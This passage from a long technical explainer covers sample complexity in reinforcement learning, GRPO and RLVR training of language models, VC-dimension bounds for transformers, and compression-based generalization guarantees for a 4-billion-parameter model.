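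Jia and colleagues show that interaction does suffice for classes of small capacity that also satisfy a condition called the sunflower property. This requires a small core of policies such that every policy in the class acts like some core policy unless it passes through one of a few special states. For singletons, the core consists of the policy that always takes action 0 and, for each of the H steps, the policy that takes action 1 in every state at that step only. A singleton policy takes action 1 at most once per episode, so its actions in any episode match those of one of these H + 1 policies. Episodes from a randomly chosen core policy can therefore be used to evaluate every singleton with importance weights of at most H + 1. With 30 decisions, the maximum weight is 31, compared with about a billion for uniformly random actions.

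It is not yet known which property of a policy class determines whether interaction alone is enough. A small capacity is necessary, and it is sufficient if the class also has the sunflower property. Li's thesis leaves open whether some version of the sunflower property is also necessary, but notes that all of its examples are consistent with this.

### Starting in the middle of a task

An agent can sometimes practise a task from the middle. If half of its practice episodes start at a late stage of a combination lock with all earlier actions correct, it can learn the last action first, then the one before, and so on back to the beginning. Each step takes only a few attempts, so the agent avoids an exponential search. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming works backwards in this way.

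The method needs a distribution of starting states that covers the task, meaning that, for some moderate C, no policy in the class visits any state more than C times as often as the distribution produces it. Its guarantee also assumes policy completeness, meaning that for every policy in the class the agent might follow later, the class contains a policy that makes the best choice now in every state. This is much stronger than requiring the class to contain the optimal policy.

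Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, found that without it, learning can take exponentially many episodes even with C = 6 in the agnostic case, where the class may not contain the optimal policy. Their environment has decoy states, reachable only through the special starting points, where the rewards are reversed. Any fixed sequence of actions from a midway start therefore succeeds exactly half the time, so the agent learns nothing by practising from those starts.

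They left open whether it would help if the class contained the optimal policy. In August 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) showed that the number of episodes needed can still be exponential in H, even if the starting points cover every possible policy with C = 4. Li obtained these results using the language model GPT 5.6 Pro.

A stricter coverage condition reduces the exponent from order H to order √H. It requires that no action in any state makes a next state more than C times as likely as the starting distribution does. Li's method then works backwards through about √H blocks of √H decisions each. Within a block, the agent acts at random and uses importance weights, which multiplies the data requirement by A^√H. Errors grow by a factor of up to C at each boundary between blocks, instead of at every step. The bound on the number of episodes contains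 the factor (A·C)^(2√H), and Li proves that some exponential dependence on √H is unavoidable. With two actions, C = 2 and H = 100, the factor is about 10^12. This is much smaller than 2^100, which is about 10^30, but still far too many episodes for most purposes.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that a simulator isn't enough by itself either. In their example, a good starting distribution exists, with C = 2, but the learner doesn't know it. The useful states are so rare that a simulator query almost never lands on one, so learning takes exponentially many queries.

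Combining the two forms of access can work even when neither is enough alone. If the agent has starting points that meet the stricter condition and can also return to any state it has already seen, it can try the same state repeatedly and use the rewards to tell real states from decoys. For environments where a small number of hidden states generate all observations, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a method whose data needs grow only polynomially with H, even when the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy.

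### The cost of finding the first success

With a simulator, the worst-case error still shrinks like 1/√n, but the constant grows like the square root of the capacity. The capacities of singletons and thresholds with 30 decisions differ by a factor of 35 million, so the amounts of data needed for the same guarantee differ by roughly the same factor. The logarithm in the VC bound matters far less, widening the bound by a factor of less than four for d = 10 and a million samples.

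The benefit of extra data follows a different curve when the agent has to explore. If the agent in the hidden-leaf tree never tries the same leaf twice, its chance of having found the prize after n episodes is n/2^H. With H = 30 decisions, the first million episodes give it a chance of about 0.09%, and the next million add the same again. The value of an extra episode therefore doesn't diminish during the search, but it falls to zero once the agent has found the prize.

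How long this search takes depends heavily on the policy that collects the data. An agent that chooses at random finds the prize once in 1.07 billion episodes on average. An agent that already picks the right action with probability 90% at each of the 30 steps, as a pretrained model might, finds it about once in 24 episodes.

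## Prompts, rollouts and noise in LLM reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with unit tests. Before this training starts, the model has already learned from a large body of text and can usually solve some of the questions, so its search is rarely as blind as the one in the hidden-leaf tree. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers without judging its reasoning. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

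### One training step

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is widely used for RLVR. With 64 prompts per step and k = 8 rollouts per prompt, one step goes as follows:

1. The training program picks 64 prompts.
2. The model writes eight complete answers to each prompt. It samples every token (a word or part of a word) at random from its own probabilities, so the eight answers usually differ.
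3. A verifier, the program that checks answers, gives each of the 512 rollouts a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training program computes an advantage for each rollout. This is its reward minus the average reward of the eight rollouts for the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those eight rewards.
5. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

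If two of the eight answers to a prompt are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.62, and each wrong one about −0.54. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update discourages every step of a wrong answer, including the correct ones.

The update uses an importance weight, the ratio of a rollout's new probability to its old one. GRPO clips this weight to remove the incentive to move it far from 1 in a single update, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares rewards with the predictions of a second network. Guo and colleagues note that this network is usually about as large as the policy and has to predict the final reward from a partial answer that the model may later revise. GRPO avoids both problems by comparing rewards with the group average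 instead.

### Which count is n

Suppose a run makes one pass through 10,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout. It produces 80,000 rewards and 800 million tokens. In a bound on how well the model will do on new prompts, the sample size n is the number of prompts, 10,000.

A million rollouts on a single prompt would give a very precise estimate of how often the model solves it, but almost no information about other prompts. The tokens in a rollout depend on each other and share one reward. Further passes through the data add gradient steps without adding prompts. Even the number of prompts can overstate the number of independent samples, because ten rewordings of one problem are closer to one sample than to ten.

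For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the standard VC bound on the gap is 27 percentage points with 10,000 samples. Counting all 80,000 rollouts as samples would lower the bound to 10.5 points, but the proof requires independent samples. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, seven of every eight rollouts are copies, so the 10.5-point bound is not justified.

When a developer will only ever use the model on a fixed list of problems, the relevant sample size is the number of rollouts. There are no new prompts to generalise to, so the only uncertainty in the score comes from the model's random sampling.

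### Fixing the sampling noise in advance

The VC proof requires each policy to have a definite outcome on each sample, but a language model can solve a prompt on one attempt and fail on the next. Ng and Jordan dealt with random simulators by drawing the random numbers in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does the same for a language model, using the Gumbel-max trick.

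At each position in the text, the model computes a score ℓ_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. Ordinary sampling picks token v with probability proportional to exp(ℓ_v/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. The Gumbel-max trick draws a random number u_v between 0 and 1 for each token, converts it into g_v = −ln(−ln u_v), and picks the token with the largest value of

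ℓ_v/τ + g_v.

This gives every token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. Choosing the largest sum is equivalent to giving each token an alarm that rings at a random time, with rate exp(ℓ_v/τ), and picking the token whose alarm rings first. Each token's chance of being first is proportional to its rate.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. At τ = 1, we can use the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20, as logits. If the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", the sums are −0.16 and 0.30, so the model writes "no". After an update raises the probability of "yes" to 90%, the sums with the same noise are 0.09 and −0.80, so the model writes "yes". The logits depend on the policy, but the noise does not.

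A table of noise for a whole rollout has one number for each position and each token in the vocabulary. For 10,000 positions and 100,000 tokens that is a billion numbers, but the table is used only in the proof and never has to be stored. For a given policy, the prompt and the table together determine the model's answer. The verifier scores that answer 0 or 1, so each policy defines a 0/1 function of the prompt and the table. With one rollout per prompt, the n pairs of prompt and table are independent draws from one distribution, so the VC bound applies, with the VC dimension d defined over such pairs.

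The same construction works when the model takes several turns with tools. If the tools always give the same response to the same call, as a database or a set of unit tests normally does, Zhu and colleagues' proof applies unchanged. The construction also allows random responses if they can be written as a function of noise that doesn't depend on the policy. The guarantee doesn't cover live services whose behaviour changes between training and use.

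### A policy that changes during training

The bound assumes that the prompts and noise tables are independent samples. The policy does not influence these, so the assumption can hold in RLVR even though the model generates its own training data and each update changes what it generates next. Before training begins, every policy in the class already has a fixed empirical risk on these samples, where a policy might be one setting of the network's parameters. The guarantee holds uniformly over the class, so it covers every policy that training produces within it.

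The reward in the guarantee can differ from the one used in training. For one task, Zhu and colleagues trained a model to translate questions into database queries. The training reward had three levels, including −1 for a malformed query, but their guarantee is about plain accuracy.

The empirical risk must, however, be measured on the final policy. The rewards logged during training came from earlier policies, so the developer has to run the finished model on the training prompts. Every prompt must also have equal weight. If the training program used medium-difficulty prompts more often, the average logged reward is for a different mix of prompts. If it wrote new prompts to target the model's weaknesses, those prompts are not draws from the original task distribution.

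Logged rewards do have one use here. During the first pass through the data, the current policy has learned only from earlier batches, so if the batches are random draws, the average reward on each new one is an unbiased estimate of that policy's true expected reward. From the second pass on, the policy has already trained on each batch, so the average may be too high.

### More rollouts or more prompts

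For a frozen policy, let p be the probability that it solves a given prompt. The average of k rollouts on that prompt has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Since p also varies from prompt to prompt, the average score over n prompts has variance

(1/n) · [ variance of p between prompts + (average of p(1 − p))/k ].

Suppose the model's probability p of solving a prompt is 90% for half the prompts and 10% for the other half. The variance of p between prompts is 0.16, and the variance between rollouts on the same prompt, p(1 − p), is 0.09 for every prompt.

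| Prompts (n) | Rollouts per prompt (k) | Total rollouts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0158 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.0131 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | 0.0127 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.0056 |

With 1,000 prompts, going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt adds 56,000 rollouts and hardly reduces the standard error, which cannot fall below 0.0126 however many rollouts are used. Doubling the number of prompts at 8 rollouts each adds only 8,000 rollouts and reduces the standard error by 29%.

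*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which difficulty varies so that p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds. The paper also warns against calculating the standard error as if all answers were independent. For 1,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, that mistake would give a standard error of 0.0056 instead of 0.0131.

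How much extra rollouts on the same prompts help to measure a model's score depends on how its success rate varies between prompts. If the model solves every prompt exactly half the time, another rollout on an old prompt is as useful as a rollout on a new one. If it always solves some prompts and never solves the others, extra rollouts on old prompts are useless.

Zhu and colleagues similarly split their bound into a prompt part that shrinks like 1/√n and a rollout part that shrinks like 1/√(nk). They computed their guarantees with 64 rollouts per prompt, which made the rollout part negligible. Hoeffding's inequality gives the prompt part alone, without the split, because the average of k rollouts on each prompt lies between 0 and 1 and the n averages are independent. The resulting bound has the same width for every k, whereas a variance-dependent bound would get somewhat tighter with more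 rollouts.

### Noise in the gradient

The variance above concerns how accurately n prompts measure a policy. Training also requires an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, from one small batch at a time. This estimate is noisy even with unlimited prompts and a new batch at every step. The noise slows training but doesn't by itself create a generalisation gap.

The gradient's variance splits into the same two parts. Let B = nk be the number of rollouts in a batch of n prompts. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) show that the variance is

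(within-prompt variance)/B + k·(between-prompt variance)/B.

For a fixed B, the gradient noise is smallest at k = 1, when every rollout has a different prompt. A test of this on a 7-billion-parameter model compared batches with one and with eight rollouts per prompt, using the same precomputed average rewards as the baseline for both. The gradient was noisier with eight rollouts per prompt, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several subjects.

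GRPO can't use k = 1, because a group of one has no other rewards for comparison. It needs several rollouts to estimate a prompt's average reward well, which leaves fewer rollouts for other prompts. Choi and colleagues need only two rollouts per prompt because they predict the average reward from the model's internal activity.

A group also has to contain both right and wrong answers, because if all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a mixed group as 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and k is the group size. At k = 8, this is 99% for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 57% for one that it solves 10% or 90% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups contain a success, and a 90% chance of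 seeing one requires about 230 rollouts.

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they can affect the model. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the gradient from one prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. This standard deviation is largest when half the answers are right. A prompt whose rewards barely vary therefore can't change the model much in one step, though a large gradient isn't always useful.

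These losses can be large. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model answer 37,970 maths prompts eight times each. For 51.4% of the prompts, the eight answers were either all correct or all wrong. Koyluoglu then compared ordinary training, which picks prompts at random, with a method that sorts the prompts into nine groups by how many of the eight answers were initially correct and favours whichever groups currently produce the most varied rewards.

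Each run had 250 steps. Random selection raised accuracy on held-out problems from 37.5% to 41.6% with 16,000 rollouts, and larger budgets didn't improve on this. The selective method reached 42.3% with 16,000 rollouts and 42.9% with 32,000. Prompts were plentiful, since even the runs that used the most served the average prompt only 0.21 times. The selective method's 1.3-point advantage over random selection came from using rollouts on better-chosen prompts.

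The saving is smaller when the rollouts used to sort the prompts are included. Sorting took eight rollouts per prompt, or about 304,000 in total, which is nearly ten times the largest training budget. Sorting is worthwhile if many runs can share the results, or if a run is much longer than these.

More rollouts per prompt can also change which solutions the model learns. Suppose the model solves a prompt in 50% of attempts, using a rare method in 2% and common methods in the other 48%. By Plyusov and colleagues' formula, the probability that a group of k rollouts changes the model but contains no example of the rare method is 48% at k = 2, 84% at k = 8, 52% at k = 32 and 8% at k = 128. Small groups often leave the model unchanged and large ones usually include the rare method, so groups of intermediate size are the most likely to strengthen the common methods at its expense.

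In experiments with GRPO, training with eight rollouts per prompt gave a higher success rate on single attempts than training with two, but a lower chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Giving less weight to prompts that the model already often solves raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average 256-attempt score across maths tests from 64.1% to 70.3%, with eight rollouts per prompt in both cases.

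### Why late progress can cost more

As a model improves, fewer of its groups of rollouts contain a failure. At a success rate of 99%, only 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures, compared with 99% of groups at a success rate of 50%. Training therefore takes about 13 times as many rollouts to produce the same number of mixed groups.

*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), gives a more detailed account for a slightly different reward. They define the relative budget ξ as the number of tokens the model may write divided by the average number it needs to reach a correct solution. A model that needs 2,000 tokens on average and may write 3,000 has ξ = 1.5. The reward is higher when the solution comes earlier, so it can keep rising after the model has learned to solve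 every problem.

When ξ is far below 1, the model almost never finishes a solution in time, and the number of rollouts needed to learn anything grows without limit. When ξ is around 1, both successes and failures are common, and learning is most efficient. When ξ is large, learning is still reliable, but each round of training adds less.

In this last regime, the gain per round shrinks like 1/ξ² for two reasons. The spread of rewards shrinks like 1/ξ, which leaves smaller differences between good and bad rollouts to learn from, and the guarantee requires policy changes that also shrink like 1/ξ. The sampling error in the update is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, so keeping it below the gain takes a number of rollouts proportional to ξ², up to logarithms.

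Under a further assumption about how solution times vary, Wachi and colleagues show that ξ grows by a roughly constant amount per round, and that the average reward falls short of the maximum by a fraction of about 1/ξ. Cutting this shortfall from 10% to 5% requires raising ξ from 10 to 20. By then, each round takes about four times as many rollouts, and the run has used about eight times as many in total.

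These numbers of rollouts are enough to guarantee progress, but the theorem doesn't show that a good method needs that many. Wachi and colleagues also leave open the case where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the usual reward in RLVR.

Their experiments, which trained models with GRPO for a fixed number of steps under different token limits, support the division into regimes. Accuracy was negligible when ξ was far below 1, rose sharply near 1, and levelled off beyond about 1.5. But these runs varied ξ by changing the token limit, not by following one model as it improved, so they don't test whether the cost per round grows like ξ².

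### How much information a reward carries

Toby Ord makes a different argument for diminishing returns, based on counting bits of information, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the right one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, when it can already predict most of the text.

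In RLVR, the model writes a whole answer and then receives only a success or failure signal, which carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if the model had a 50% chance of success, because a more predictable result is less informative. At a success rate of 90%, the result provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% only 0.08. With answers of 10,000 tokens, RLVR therefore provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, this falls to a millionth of a bit per token, which Ord estimates is about a millionth of what pretraining provides.

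Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, partial rewards can carry more than one bit, and much of the information in pretraining text, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little value. He suggests that RL still works so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. On this view, its low information rate would show up mainly as less improvement on tasks outside the training set.

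The strongest reply is that the single bit from a verifier measures exactly whether the model succeeded. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting everything in a text, and very little of that bears on whether it can solve a particular kind of problem, so most of the pretraining signal is noise for that purpose. A few bits from a verifier can improve a model a lot if it already has most of the skills and only has to use them more reliably.

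Koyluoglu's runs fit this reply. With random selection, 16,000 rewards, which amount to only 2 kilobytes at one bit each, raised held-out accuracy by 4.1 points. Another sign is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers generally works less well than RL, even though it provides a signal on every token and should work far better if bits per token decided the matter.

The few bits of RLVR are enough only when pretraining has brought the model close to the goal. A model can't learn a language from scratch by being told whether each page it writes is acceptable, because that would take far more bits than the rewards provide. Game-playing systems that started with no knowledge needed enormous numbers of games. RL's efficiency therefore depends on the much larger amount of information the model gained in pretraining. With this limit, the reply is compatible with Ord's ceiling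 and with his view that the gains are narrow, but not with the inference that few bits per token mean little improvement on the task.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines a related puzzle in training from human preferences. In the two-stage method, a reward model learns from human judgements, and the language model then learns from the reward model. The second stage can't add information about what people prefer, yet this method works better than training the language model directly on the judgements. In a test on summarising posts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, summaries from the two-stage method beat human-written ones 56.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% for direct training with the same number of gradient steps.

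The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model is therefore easy to learn, and the second stage considers only policies that are best according to some simple reward model. With fewer policies to choose from, the method needs less data. VC bounds rely on similar reasoning, since a smaller class needs fewer samples. However, the experiments don't involve a verifier, whereas in RLVR every check of a new answer adds information.

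The VC bound does not include the number of bits per token or how relevant those bits are to the task. An answer of 100 tokens and one of a million tokens both count as one sample, although Ord's figure for bits per token differs between them by a factor of 10,000. A second rollout on the same prompt can provide up to one more bit for learning, but it does not increase n.

The two ways of counting differ most for a model that almost never fails. Its successes carry hardly any bits because they are so predictable, and GRPO makes no update when there are no failures to compare them with. But if the prompts are new to the model, a long run of successes is strong evidence about its true success rate. After 10,000 new prompts without a failure, the true failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

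## What the bounds say for models with billions of parameters

For a VC dimension of d = 10, a million samples reduce the standard VC bound to 3.3 percentage points. Modern language models have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and their VC dimension can exceed the number of weights.

### The VC dimension of neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through L layers of simple units, with W weights in total. Many of the units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension such a network can have is of order W·L·log W when L is much smaller than W.

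The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many answers. The network in the proof has one weight for each row of a grid of points, and the binary digits of that weight list the correct answers for the row. The first layer selects the weight for a point's row, and the remaining layers read the digit for its column. With more layers, the network can read more digits. The sine rules similarly stored many answers in a single number.

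Language models are transformers, which also use attention to let each position in a text draw information from other positions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses hard attention, a simplified version that reads only from the position with the highest score. For an input of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order L·W·log(TW), and some architectures nearly reach this bound.

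The proof divides the possible weight settings into regions. Within a region, every comparison between positions has the same result and the same ReLUs are active, so the output is a polynomial in the weights. An older theorem limits how many yes-or-no patterns such polynomials can produce. The number of comparisons grows like T³, but only its logarithm appears in the bound. With 4 billion weights, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the bound by only about 24%. A similar formula holds for a model that writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, if it is trained on complete worked solutions.

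Real language models use softmax attention, which reads from all positions at once in proportions that depend on exponentials, and this makes the patterns much harder to count. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer of fixed size grows no faster than T⁴. It also gives an example whose VC dimension grows in proportion to T.

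| Network | VC dimension, up to constants |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU network | W·L·log W |
| Transformer with hard attention | L·W·log(TW) |
| Softmax transformer of fixed size | at most T⁴, and at least T in some cases |

All these results allow weights of unlimited precision. If a computer stores each of 4 billion weights in 16 bits, there are at most 2^(64 billion) different models, so d is at most 64 billion.

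### More prompts than anyone has

Suppose d is 4 billion, one for each weight of a small language model. This is a low value, since W·L·log W would be hundreds or thousands of times larger. A developer would need about 34 trillion prompts (8,600·d) to bring the standard VC bound below 10 points, and about 175 billion even to bring it below 100 points.

The largest RLVR dataset discussed below has 2.5 million prompts, and at that size adding data doesn't shrink the bound. As long as 2n is less than d, the class may produce all 2^(2n) outcome patterns on the real and ghost samples, and the formula gives about 333 points whatever n is. For example, doubling the data from one million to two million prompts leaves the bound unchanged.

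For 16-bit weights, the finite-class bound is better, but a 10-point guarantee still requires about 2.2 × 10^12 prompts, nearly a million times as many as the largest dataset has.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks used in practice can easily fit random data. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), this surprising result renewed interest in why such networks generalise at all.

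If a network fits random yes-or-no labels perfectly, its training accuracy is 100% and its true accuracy is 50%, so the gap between them is 50 points. The same network, trained on real labels, can also fit them perfectly and do well on new data. A distribution-free bound for the whole class is the same in both cases, so it can't be below 50 points. Any explanation of the small gap on real data has to use something else, such as which of the many perfect fits the training method tends to find.

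Many researchers therefore replaced the number of weights in their bounds with measures of the weights' size, such as how far training had moved them from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how these bounds change with the number of training examples, n, by training five-layer networks on handwritten digits from MNIST. The test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the weights moved further with more data, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, doubling the training set cuts the error by about 26% and raises the bounds by at least 60%. These networks learned from one example at a time, and the bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

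So a bound can grow while the error it is supposed to limit shrinks. The older bounds based on counting weights are vacuous, but they at least shrink as n grows.

### The case against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that in some cases no better choice of class would help. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and a very large number that contain only noise. Training multiplies each input by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the sum as the weights of a linear classifier.

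With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the numbers work out as follows:

- On a new input, the informative coordinates contribute 4 in favour of the right label. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy inside the weights. This adds about 32, for a total of 36 in favour of the right label.
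- If we reverse the sign of the noise in a training input, the 32 counts against the right label. The total is −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a dataset that the classifier gets entirely wrong. But the noise is equally likely to have either sign, so this dataset was exactly as likely as the original.

Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the class to have nearly the same error on the dataset as on new data, for all but a fraction δ of datasets. The excluded fraction can't include all the reversed datasets, because they are as common as the originals. Even if the class contains only classifiers that this training method produces, all of them nearly perfect on new data, at least one will misclassify every example in some remaining dataset. The best possible uniform bound is therefore close to 100 percentage points,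 while the true gap is close to zero.

A similar construction worked on a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. Its test error fell like 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were 60,000.

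The argument applies only to two-sided bounds, which also restrict how much worse a model can do in training than on new data. The usual techniques don't produce purely one-sided bounds. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work when training explicitly penalises large weights.

There is also no conflict with the theorem that learning requires a finite VC dimension, because that theorem concerns success on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for such success and still fail to explain why one method does well on one distribution.

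### Certifying a simpler model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) replied with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare the trained model π̂ with a simpler surrogate q and split the gap into three parts:

L(π̂) − L̂(π̂) = [L(π̂) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L̂(q)] + [L̂(q) − L̂(π̂)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part, the surrogate's gap. Other methods can show that the trained model and the surrogate perform similarly. In the noisy example, an obvious surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few nonzero weights, so its gap is easy to bound, and it makes nearly the same decisions on new inputs as the original classifier.

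Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this simplified classifier, and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original generalises. Negrea and colleagues concede part of the point. For one of their examples, linear regression with more features than observations, they prove that no class containing the learned model has a small uniform gap. Their surrogate is the model that training would have produced from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence can therefore explain part of the result, but comparing the surrogate with the learned model requires a separate argument.

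Researchers are still studying the VC dimension of transformers in 2026, although Yang and colleagues present it partly as a baseline for theories that use the size of the weights. The bounds that give useful numbers apply to altered models. Nagarajan and Kolter noted in 2019 that the tighter bounds of the time held only for compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks. The 2026 guarantee for RLVR also holds only for a modified model.

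### Weighting models by description length

A compression bound starts from a code fixed before anyone sees the training data. The code assigns each model a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Suppose four models have the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. If we give each model the weight 2^(−length), the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. By Kraft's inequality, the weights in such a code never add up to more than 1, even for infinitely many models.

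The union bound for N policies gave each policy an equal share of the failure probability δ. Here, a model h with a description of C(h) bits gets the share δ·2^(−C(h)). One-sided Hoeffding says that its true risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model,

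L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √( (C(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If all descriptions have b bits, there are at most 2^b models, and this bound reduces to the finite-class bound. When lengths vary, models with shorter descriptions get a tighter guarantee. For a fixed description length, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, with no logarithm of n.

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalises this step. It allows any prior, meaning any way of distributing a total weight of 1 over the models before the data arrive, and replaces C(h)·ln 2 with ln(1/(weight of h)). It also covers choosing a model at random, with a penalty that depends on how far the probabilities of that choice differ from the prior.

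This approach has a large advantage for RLVR because the developer can treat the pretrained model as part of the code. The description then has to cover only the changes made during RLVR, not the model's billions of weights. For a 10-point guarantee, each bit of description requires about 35 prompts, so 456,285 prompts allow a description of up to about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes.

### A guarantee for a 4-billion-parameter model

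In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues used this method to produce the first non-vacuous bounds for RLVR models with billions of weights. For n prompts, k rollouts per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model h,

L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ (1 + 1/√k)·√( (C(h)·ln 2 + 2·ln C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The term 2·ln C(h) accounts for marking where the description ends. The factor 1 + 1/√k accounts for sampling noise in the rollouts, which the Gumbel-max trick separates from the policy.

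The hard part is to find a model that is both accurate and short to describe. A standard way to fine-tune a large model is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. Even the smallest version, rank 1, is more than 500 times too big for the available bits, according to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the work. But the theorem places no restriction on how training finds the final model, so Zhu and colleagues could use a large adapter for the search and a tiny one for the result:

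1. They trained a teacher with RLVR, starting from the language model Qwen3.5-4B and using ordinary LoRA with rank 64.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and at every token the training program compared its probabilities with the teacher's. This method, on-policy distillation, provides a signal on each token instead of one reward per answer.
3. The student used TinyLoRA, which has only 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. Fixed random matrices and the original weights turn these numbers into full-sized updates.
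4. They quantised the student, which means that they rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

For mathematics, the list of rounded values takes 7,642 bits, and describing the five possible values takes another 80. A further 4 bits account for choosing the best of ten different numbers of levels. The total is 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. The programming student takes only 3,426 bits, because more than 80% of its numbers have the same value, close to zero.

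Zhu and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries (Text-to-SQL). The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below their measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The margin over the original model was largest for Text-to-SQL, where the original scored about 5%. Part of that margin may come simply from learning the strict answer format.

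Ordinary LoRA with rank 1 gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. With a smaller base model of 2 billion weights, the bounds for rank-1 LoRA were only slightly better than random guessing. Training the TinyLoRA student directly with RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by about 15 points on average. Accuracy collapsed with only two rounding levels, and with many levels the description grew faster than accuracy improved.

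### What doubling the prompts buys

The formula shows how much the guarantee improves with more data. The next table gives only the square-root part, in percentage points, for δ = 0.05 and the description lengths that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Domain | Prompts (n) | Description (bits) | Penalty | Penalty with 2n prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
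| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

(For programming and general knowledge, Zhu and colleagues report penalties of 7 to 8 points, more than their own description lengths imply.)

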